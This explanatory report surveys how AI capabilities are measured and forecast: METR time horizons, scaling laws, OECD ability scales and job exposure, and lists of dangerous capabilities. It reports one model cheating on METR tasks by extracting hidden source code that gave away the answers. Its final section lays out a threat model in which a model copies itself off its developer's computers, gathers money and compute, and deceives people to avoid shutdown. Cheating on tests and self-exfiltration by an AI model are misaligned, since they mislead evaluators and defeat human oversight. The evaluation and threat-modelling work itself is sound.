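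A ranking of weaknesses can also change with the next model. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6 Astra's weakest category was vision, at 73.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision, and its weakest category was reasoning and language, at 88.9%, the same as its predecessor's score. The 1.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is too small to mean much, but a developer who had put vision at the top of the list because of GPT-6 Astra would need to reconsider.

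## How well do capability measures forecast AI progress?

Capability profiles go out of date quickly, so anyone who plans around one also needs a forecast. A forecast of AI progress can mean three different things:

- a known model's score on a test that it hasn't taken
- the scores of models that don't exist yet
- the date of an event in the world, such as AI doing most of a software company's work

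Capability measures predict a known model's score on a new test fairly well, and the scores of future models less well. They predict the dates of events poorly, because those dates also depend on whether real work resembles the test and when companies will trust a model to do it.

### Observational scaling laws

The scaling laws Kearns fitted predict a model's score from its size. Developers more often predict it from training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. Such a law is usually fitted to three to five models from one family, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2. It doesn't apply to other families, which may get more capability from the same compute.

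In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined model families by running a principal component analysis on the standard benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted these three as general, reasoning and programming capability. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute.

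Their method has two steps, shown here for a single component S and a model trained with compute C:

S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of success on a harder test = βS + α

Each family has its own θ and ν, but all families share the same β and α. Suppose family A has S = log₁₀C − 22 and the more efficient family B has S = log₁₀C − 21. With 10²⁴ calculations, A's model has S = 2 and B's has S = 3. If the log-odds on an agent test are 2S − 5, A's model should score 27% and B's 73%. An analyst who doesn't know how much compute a model used can calculate S from its benchmark scores instead.

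Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tests of agents using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and found that programming ability mattered most. They also used models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict some "emergent" abilities, which rose along a smooth S-shaped curve even though they had seemed to appear suddenly in large models.

The GPT-4 result is impressive, but the forecast used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the model had to exist already. Forecasting a future model also requires guessing its compute and how efficient its model family will be.

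Later results suggest that the method works best when it doesn't extrapolate far. Kearns predicted the top models' scores fairly well from their scores on other tasks, but the factors that Maimon and colleagues took from older models fitted newer ones badly. Benchmarks also become less useful as inputs when models improve. Ruan and colleagues used GSM8K, for example, but once every strong model gets nearly full marks on it, it can't help predict which of them will make the better agent.

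### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids some of this problem by measuring capability in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Ho and colleagues used time horizons to check their index.

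METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time. The chance of success is one half when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. An 80% chance has log-odds of about 1.39, so the same model's 80% horizon is 26 minutes.

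A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

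METR's human times are for people new to the project. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 was about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The following month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate amounts to tenfold growth a year,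 compared with about 3.3-fold when the doubling time is seven months.

### How far off could the horizons be?

The horizons are much less certain than the trend. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had human times that were measured rather than estimated. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

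ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much the human task times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow, but an error that grows with task length would. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers, the human times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

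A different set of tasks shows a similar trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months on machine learning problems, but its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 38 hours, compared with METR's 12. It uses a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take humans, not measured times.

When horizons double every 129 days, a factor of 2.3 equals only about five months of progress. The growth rate matters more for distant forecasts. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings, or 19 to 29 months across the interval for the doubling time.

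Cheating can cause larger errors. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. These are the horizons under three ways of scoring such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
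| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The gap between the top and bottom rows equals more than a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The lowest may well be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and the highest includes credit for work the model didn't do.

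A task that takes people ten times as long isn't always much harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but that the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The paper's curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

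Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their result is a reason not to read much into the growth that happened while models were crossing the flat stretch, which includes GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes. It also doesn't show whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, among the week-long and month-long tasks models are now reaching.

### Forecasts on four scales

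Time horizons mostly describe software work. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026) tried to forecast several kinds of ability and to place people on the same scales. A single index such as Epoch's can't do this, because most people get nearly full marks on the ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite.

The lab modeled each test-taker as having four abilities instead of one. For each benchmark, it gave every ability a weight that determined how much that ability counted towards the score. It added the weighted abilities together, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. It then subtracted the benchmark's difficulty and converted the result into an expected score, using an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing.

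The analysis included nine groups of people as extra test-takers, among them average people, "skilled generalists" (such as people with or studying for a doctorate in another field), domain experts, committees of experts, and top performers. The lab named each of the four scales, or axes, after the benchmarks that depend on it most. It made its forecasts at the end of August 2026 by extrapolating the best models' progress from the previous year and a half.

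| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | Probably ahead of average people, behind experts | Pass domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and WMDP's biology and chemistry questions | Ahead of every human group | Already passed |
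| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and GBAEval (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists | Pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Not tested | None |

Models' lead over human experts in science is less meaningful than it seems. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and chemistry PhDs scored 43%, but the questions cover the whole of chemistry, so they reward broad recall rather than the ability to do research. On the old question-answering tests, people seem to be ahead only because nobody has tested recent models on them.

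The main weakness is a lack of data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the lab ran the analysis without further assumptions, some runs produced one set of axes and the others produced a second set.

The lab then required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The runs still produced different axes until the lab added a milder assumption, that each new model in a family tends to improve on the one before, and by more if more time has passed. With three axes instead of four, the runs produced different axes even under all of these assumptions.

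These assumptions seem reasonable, and they helped the four-axis model predict scores left out of the analysis. The model predicted those scores far better than a single index did, which is good evidence for more than one dimension. But the particular four dimensions depend partly on what the lab assumed.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places. In those four, people are much lower on the agentic axis, where the best models will soon have passed every group. People are also somewhat higher in fluid intelligence, where the best models haven't yet caught up with the average person. Both versions fit the scores equally well and give the best models similar positions. People's position on the agentic axis depends on only a few measurements, so more human test results would improve these forecasts more than another set of model scores would.

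The dates in the table come from the other six runs. Their 95% intervals still stretch over several more years and are widest for agentic capabilities.

### What did people expect?

Past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, though recent ones have more often underestimated it. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

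A steady rise in capability can produce a jump like this. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 1 every two months. A score of 5% becomes 13% after two months, 28% after four and 98% after fourteen. A straight line through the first two scores would predict only 58% after fourteen months. Using log-odds avoids that mistake, but Tier 4 would still have been hard to forecast, because a score of 5% on such a small set represents only about two correct answers, too few to estimate a rate of growth.

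Forecasts of time horizons are easier to check because the forecasters gave numbers:

| Forecast or scenario | Expected horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast scenario for August 2025 | 8 hours | About 2¼ hours (GPT-5) |
| Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours within weeks, and a working week by November |
| Forecast for 2028, without written reasoning | 7 minutes | Probably 15 to 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |

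In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably good arguments that progress would be very fast that year because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Progress turned out to be perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

In January, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by December, and raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. Cotra gave a 20% chance that the figure would exceed about 40 hours, a working week. The November result is near the top of what Cotra thought likely, though the comparison is rough because the result comes from a longer set of tasks.

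The last forecast in the table is for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. It used data up to April 2026 and predicted that these models' time horizons would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's horizon may already be that long, although the estimate is imprecise because Astra did so well on the test tasks.

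All these forecasts depend on a guess about whether the rate will change. METR recently estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of this, but it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't judge this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. And an acceleration on this kind of index may only reflect its units, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, the essay on equal intervals discussed earlier.

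### Does extrapolation miss what makes tasks hard?

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only from scores that have already begun to rise. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works only for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. Since most future economic gains should come from tasks AI can't do yet, extrapolation will underestimate AI's effects.

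Erdil's best evidence is a series of failed forecasts. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules, which deep learning soon disproved. Economists then described AI as a "prediction machine", shortly before models began to write essays and code. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that omitted answering questions, reading comprehension, programming and mathematics, all of which were among AI's most prominent capabilities by 2025. A list of capabilities from 2026 may well have similar gaps.

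Erdil would instead ask what makes a task intrinsically hard, including how much computation the brain needs for it, whether there is plenty of training data, and how many resources it takes to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Evolution has had a very long time to improve perception and movement but little time to improve scientific reasoning, so in March 2025 Erdil expected AI to catch up with people in science sooner than an extrapolator would think. This fits what has happened since, as GPT-6 Astra solves research-level mathematics problems but miscounts coloured rings.

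The method is much weaker at giving dates. Erdil estimates that developers already have enough computing power and data to match a human brain on most tasks, and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil guesses that finding one will take between 10³⁰ calculations, roughly the most that people had done so far, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of finding one by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says that the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The 20% comes almost entirely from assuming that every power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that.

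It seems reasonable to extrapolate trends a year or two ahead on tasks where scores are already rising, and to use arguments like Erdil's to guess which other tasks models will start to improve on. Neither method reliably predicts when models will gain a capability that none has yet.

A newer dispute centres on how hard it is to judge an attempt at a task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on millions of attempts. Training a model this way to choose research directions is much harder, because nobody may know for months whether a choice was good.

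METR's November update contains some evidence that models do worse on tasks that are harder to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had earlier found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

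*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on real internal research work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons doubled every 129 days, those for real work would be a little under two years behind those for benchmarks. But Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from models' scores on the Epoch index, so part of the gap may come from that estimate.

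These results are good evidence that the gap is large, but there is less evidence that it is growing. METR's two judgement tasks measure the gap at only one point in time, and Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than the forecasts rests on OpenAI's figures from June to October. The benchmark trend would still be a useful early warning if the gap stayed at two years, but if the gap keeps growing, a horizon of a month or a year on METR's tasks will be less and less useful for predicting when AI can do a researcher's job.

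### Which events are worth forecasting?

Even a perfect forecast of scores wouldn't settle when "AGI" will arrive, because people disagree about what the term means. "Transformative AI" is also ambiguous. It originally meant AI that precipitates a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Suppose the AI of 2025 would have taken ten years to bring about such a change, but the AI of 2026 takes one. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could still disagree about whether transformative AI arrived in 2025, when systems were already capable of the change, or in 2026, with the systems that caused it.

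The term "high-level machine intelligence" is clearer. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But machines would probably reach that level after most of the changes people want to prepare for.

A good event to forecast is one that matters, that people can check, and that depends on AI systems rather than on laws or wages. These criteria conflict. Anyone can check whether a model has passed 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but little in the world changed on the day one did. Unemployment matters a great deal, but it depends on much more than AI.

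A reasonable compromise is to forecast intermediate events, such as the first time a model completes 80% of the week-long projects that a company would otherwise give its own engineers. The order of these events and the time between them may be more useful than a single date for AGI to someone deciding what to prepare for.

Surveys of experts also need precisely worded questions. A question about when AI "will" do a job could mean when AI becomes able to do it or when employers start using AI for it. Respondents need to know whether to assume that no catastrophe happens first and that safety concerns don't slow development.

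## How do governments compare AI capabilities with human work?

Governments that plan schools, retraining and unemployment benefits need to know which jobs AI could do, and they can't learn this from benchmark scores. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, has tried to find out by rating AI on nine human abilities and comparing the ratings with the abilities that about 900 occupations require. Most economists who study AI and work compare AI with tasks rather than abilities.

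### What economists gain from tasks

Economists used to ask which occupations a technology would affect. Since a 2003 study of computerisation by Autor, Levy and Murnane, many have treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks, because a technology can take over one task without affecting the others. Looking at tasks also makes it easier to compare sectors. Offices of every kind keep records, so software that automates record-keeping affects many sectors at once, as *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) points out.

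The best-known task ratings date from 2023, when Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked seven newer models a similar question about 18,796 combinations of occupation and task from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system alone can halve the time and 0 if AI can't halve it. It scores δ, usually ½, if the speed-up would also require other software, access to company data or the ability to interpret images. An occupation's exposure is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on tasks that take more time.

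Suppose an insurance clerk spends 30% of the day on tasks that score 1, 50% on tasks that score δ, and 20% on tasks that score 0. The clerk's exposure is 55% if δ is ½, but 30% if δ is 0 and 80% if δ is 1. No data can show which value is right, because δ is the credit given to AI for software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues found that their main index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings do when δ is ½, but more when δ is 0.

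Such ratings are also hard to check against what people do with AI. Anthropic publishes data on which O\*NET tasks people use Claude for, but it counts a task only if the task's 2023 rating was at least ½. Anthropic's measure is therefore zero for any task that GPT-4 rated 0, even if people use Claude for it.

An occupation's average can also hide differences between the people in it. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises existing indices for treating everyone in an occupation as if they did the same mix of tasks.

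### Why the OECD chose abilities instead

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) gives two main reasons for moving away from the task approach. First, there are thousands of tasks, too many for a policymaker to follow, but relatively few basic abilities. Second, a single task usually requires several abilities, which AI may acquire at different times.

Ratings of tasks also go out of date with each new model. Economists were still using the 2023 ratings in 2026. Prunty and colleagues, whose survey of workers appears above, recommend asking workers what a task demands instead of whether today's AI can do it. Workers can judge a task's demands better than they can judge AI, and they don't need to be asked again for each new model.

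A list of nine abilities is of little help in predicting which part of a job will change first. A language model may have all the abilities needed to process an invoice and still fail because it can't access the company's accounts. A rating of the task itself can reflect this lack of access directly.

The case for comparing AI with human work by abilities rather than tasks gets stronger as AI becomes more general. *Assessing employment and labour issues* argues that AI disrupts work task by task, but predicts this will hold only while AI systems are narrow. An improvement in a general-purpose model's reasoning can affect thousands of tasks at once, and is easier to describe as a change in one ability.

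### Fourteen abilities between jobs and benchmarks

An earlier framework from the European Commission's research centre used both tasks and abilities. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, wanted to connect work with AI benchmarks, but the two have little in common on the surface. Nobody plays Go for an employer, for example, but a program that plays it well needs planning, which many jobs also require. The researchers therefore linked both sides to 14 cognitive abilities:

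- memory
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning and acting
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
- metacognition

They drew these from human psychology, research on animals and the main areas of AI. They listed two abilities separately if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Zhou and colleagues later refined part of the list for their ADeLe scales.

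For human work, the researchers used surveys and O\*NET to estimate how much each of 119 occupations involves each of 59 tasks. Six annotators then marked the abilities each task requires, and an ability counted if at least two marked it. For calculating prices, all six marked quantitative reasoning but only one marked memory, so memory didn't count. Resolving conflicts and negotiating required seven abilities, and standing required none. From this, the researchers calculated how much each occupation relies on each ability, as shares that add up to 100%.

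Specialists marked which abilities each of 328 AI benchmarks requires, and the researchers estimated how much AI research was going into each ability. The researchers then multiplied each estimate by the occupation's share for the same ability and added up the 14 results.

Tolan and colleagues compare a surgeon with someone who classifies offensive images online. If 30% of AI research concerned vision and 4% concerned sensorimotor skills, a classifier whose job is all vision would have an exposure of 0.30. A surgeon whose job is half vision and half sensorimotor skill would have an exposure of 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. Both jobs need vision, but better computer vision alone is less useful to the surgeon.

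This measure counts research effort rather than results, so an ability on which researchers have made no progress for years can look the same as one they have mastered. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that effort isn't necessarily a good guide to progress. They also found that some of the most heavily researched areas, including vision and hearing, mattered for tasks that take up relatively little working time in rich countries.

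### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD rates what AI has already achieved. It released its AI Capability Indicators as a beta version in June 2025, after five years of work. According to the OECD's summary, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them, some judging the whole framework and others a single scale. The report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release.

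Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything that people can do with the ability. The scale for manipulation, or handling objects, shows how the levels work:

| Level | What a robot can handle | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rigid, simply shaped objects in known positions | Moving cereal boxes in a warehouse |
| 2 | Varied shapes and some pliable materials, placed at random within a set area | Putting toy blocks in a container |
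| 3 | Moderate clutter, and reflective or low-friction surfaces | Setting a table |
| 4 | Heavy clutter, soft objects and objects with moving parts, though less efficiently than a person | Unloading a dishwasher |
| 5 | Any object in any surroundings, as well as a skilled person | Helping someone dress |

AI's rating is the highest level at which at least one system performs robustly and reliably. Factory robots sort and move objects well in controlled surroundings but struggle when the objects or their positions vary a lot, so the experts rated manipulation at level 2. They had 11 benchmark tasks as evidence and found no benchmark that fully covers level 4 or 5.

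For vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. They rated AI vision at level 3, the highest level at which performance was robust.

Where there were no good tests, experts used other evidence and their own judgement. For memory, they looked at how AI systems work and inferred what the systems could store, retrieve and learn. For robotic intelligence, which combines perception, movement and decision-making, they held workshops and interviewed researchers. They also judged 32 components of vision using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers.

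These are the ratings, which the OECD dates to November 2024:

| Scale | Level | System with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs for logistics |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which plays board games |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The best language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
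| Vision | 3 | The best computer vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots |

Every rating is 2 or 3, partly because the experts put past achievements at the bottom of each scale and unsolved problems at the top. So a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean 60% of human ability.

The OECD also gives two rules for reaching a level. In one chapter, a system must have all aspects of the ability up to that level, while in another it needs only most of them. GPT-4o got its level 3 rating for language under the looser rule, because it had most of the skills at that level but reasoned poorly and made things up.

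### Best at everything, but not in one machine

A set of ratings like this combines the best results of several AI systems rather than describing a single one. The rating of 3 for creativity was based on AlphaZero, while language models were typically at level 2. A job that needed level 3 in both language and creativity would therefore show no gap between its requirements and the ratings, even though GPT-4o was below level 3 in creativity and AlphaZero couldn't process language.

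Two systems with the same rating can have different abilities. GPT-4o and AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o is good at remembering earlier parts of a conversation but has no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. The OECD warns that skills from narrow applications may be hard to combine in a general system, so we can't assume that a company could get both sets of abilities by connecting the two.

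The same level also represents different degrees of human skill for different abilities. In the full scales, the OECD compares level 5 for manipulation with a skilled human. It compares level 5 for creativity with world-class creators and places the general population at level 4. Level 5 for language includes learning any language on the fly from a small amount of data, which most people cannot do.

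The scales also differ on how hard particular problems are. The experts expect AI to stop hallucinating (making things up) at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but they put the ability to critically evaluate one's own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD accepts that it may need to harmonise these levels.

### Has the OECD updated the ratings?

The OECD planned to first update its AI capability ratings at the beginning of 2026, then survey an expert panel monthly and hold a workshop on levels that lack good tests. In mid-2026, it announced a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI on the page for its project *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, but no revised ratings, panel or workshop. None of these seem to have appeared since, so the published ratings are now two years old.

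Some of these ratings are almost certainly too low. In 2024 the experts considered language models too brittle for level 3 in problem solving, even after looking at a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. That level includes mathematics and science problems described in everyday words, like those in school exams. These are far easier than the research problems GPT-6 Astra solves. But the level also includes social and ethical reasoning, so a good mathematics score isn't enough to determine the rating.

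An update might not raise every rating. Vision systems still make elementary mistakes, and level 4 for knowledge, learning and memory requires continuous learning through interaction, not just more factual knowledge. The scales' descriptions should stay useful for years because the OECD based them on human abilities, but they will be of little help to governments unless someone revises the ratings.

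### From nine scales to 900 occupations

The OECD compares AI with jobs by rating both on the same nine scales. Its 2025 plan was to ask people familiar with a sample of jobs what level each job requires, then use AI and statistics to extend their answers to the rest of O\*NET. The difference between the level a job requires and AI's level shows what AI still lacks.

In *The OECD AI exposure measure*, OECD (2026) turns these differences into a Capability Gap index. A smaller gap means that the occupation is more exposed. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports these figures for groups of occupations:

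| Occupational group | Gap |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Bookkeeping clerks, billing clerks and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. Chief executives, psychiatrists, firefighters and judges are among the least exposed.

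The large gap between AI capabilities and the demands of teaching comes from tasks such as adapting methods and materials to students' different needs, which O\*NET lists as part of a teacher's work. The OECD tentatively judges that this task requires level 5 in language, to give clear explanations and feedback to very different students; level 5 in social interaction, to build rapport and respond to emotions; and level 4 in problem solving, to work out what is keeping a student from understanding.

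| Scale | Level needed | AI in November 2024 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The three shortfalls add up to seven, and would add up to four if AI gained one level on each scale. The figure of 5.8 for educational instruction describes whole occupations, so it can differ from the total for one demanding task.

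The language shortfall is probably overstated. The task requires the nuance of level 5, but that level also includes learning any language on the fly, which few teachers could do. If the job needs only some level 5 abilities, AI could become good enough to do it while still rated at level 4.

Adding up the shortfalls also treats one level as equal on every scale, although a two-level gap in manipulation may take far more work to close than one-level gaps in both language and vision. The nine separate gaps are therefore more useful for planning retraining, and they also show whether a job is more exposed to chatbots or to robots.

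The age of the ratings also matters. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to parts of management and the life sciences. At least for computing, this scenario seems closer to the present than the published results are, since GPT-6 Astra can already finish software tasks that take people about a working week.

### Why exposure doesn't predict job loss

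A gap of zero means that AI systems, taken together, have the abilities a job requires. An employer still has to find a suitable product, pay for it, reorganise the work and comply with the law. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD says it does not intend the measure to predict automation or job loss.

When employers adopt AI, the number of jobs still depends on how much more of the product people buy. If AI halves the time it takes to write a report and clients still want 100 reports, half the work disappears. If lower prices lead clients to order 300, there is 50% more work than before. Jeffrey Roach, an economist at the investment firm LPL Financial, sees signs of both outcomes. Diagnostic imaging centres are hiring to meet higher demand even though AI does more of the analysis, but demand for bookkeeping has fallen. These are only two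 examples, and other things may have affected employment in both.

*Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, a 2022 OECD study of 23 countries, found no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment growth. In occupations where people used computers a lot, however, greater exposure went with faster growth. The AI of that period was much weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show that exposed workers' jobs are safe now.

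## How are lists of dangerous capabilities drawn up and used?

Regulators and AI developers list the capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. They use these lists to decide what to test before releasing a model and how strong its safeguards need to be.

### From a harm to a list

Analysts draw up a list from a threat model by tracing the steps that lead to a particular harm and asking which capabilities each step requires.

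Suppose the harm is that a model copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control and keeps running there.

| Step | Capability the model needs | How the step could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy leaves the developer's computers | Exploiting security flaws | A thief takes it, or the developer publishes the model |
| The copy gets money and computing power | Earning or stealing money online | A sympathiser pays |
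| The copy starts running on new computers | Setting up complex software | An engineer does it |
| Nobody shuts the copy down | Planning ahead and deceiving people | Nobody is looking for it |

The middle column lists the dangerous capabilities. A model with an 80% chance of completing each of the first three steps and a 1% chance of completing the last would complete all four about 0.5% of the time, if these chances are independent. If its chance at the last step rose to 50%, it would complete all four about 26% of the time. Testers who know this would watch planning and deception most closely.

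*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) lists the capabilities into which Anthropic and OpenAI divided autonomy at the time. The two companies' lists were similar. Both included self-replication, gathering resources and dealing with attempts at shutdown, but only Anthropic's included deceiving people and only OpenAI's included self-improvement.

### What is on the lists?

An influential early list comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane and colleagues (2023), who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They named nine dangerous capabilities, which make up the first column of the table below. The other columns show what became of them in four later documents:

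- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers three threat models: misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025
- the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act

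| Shevlane and colleagues | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Not a threat model of its own | Tracked | Tracked | Main risk |
| Deception | Part of misalignment | Under research | Part of misalignment | Listed capability |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 | Main risk |
| Political strategy | No | No | No | No separate entry |
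| Weapons acquisition | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological tracked, nuclear and radiological under research | All four kinds | Main risk, all four kinds |
| Long-horizon planning | No separate entry | Under research | No separate entry | Listed capability |
| AI development | Yes | Tracked | Tracked | Listed capability |
| Situational awareness (such as knowing when it is in a test) | Part of misalignment | No separate entry | Part of misalignment | Listed capability |
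| Self-proliferation | No separate entry | Under research | No separate entry | Listed capability |

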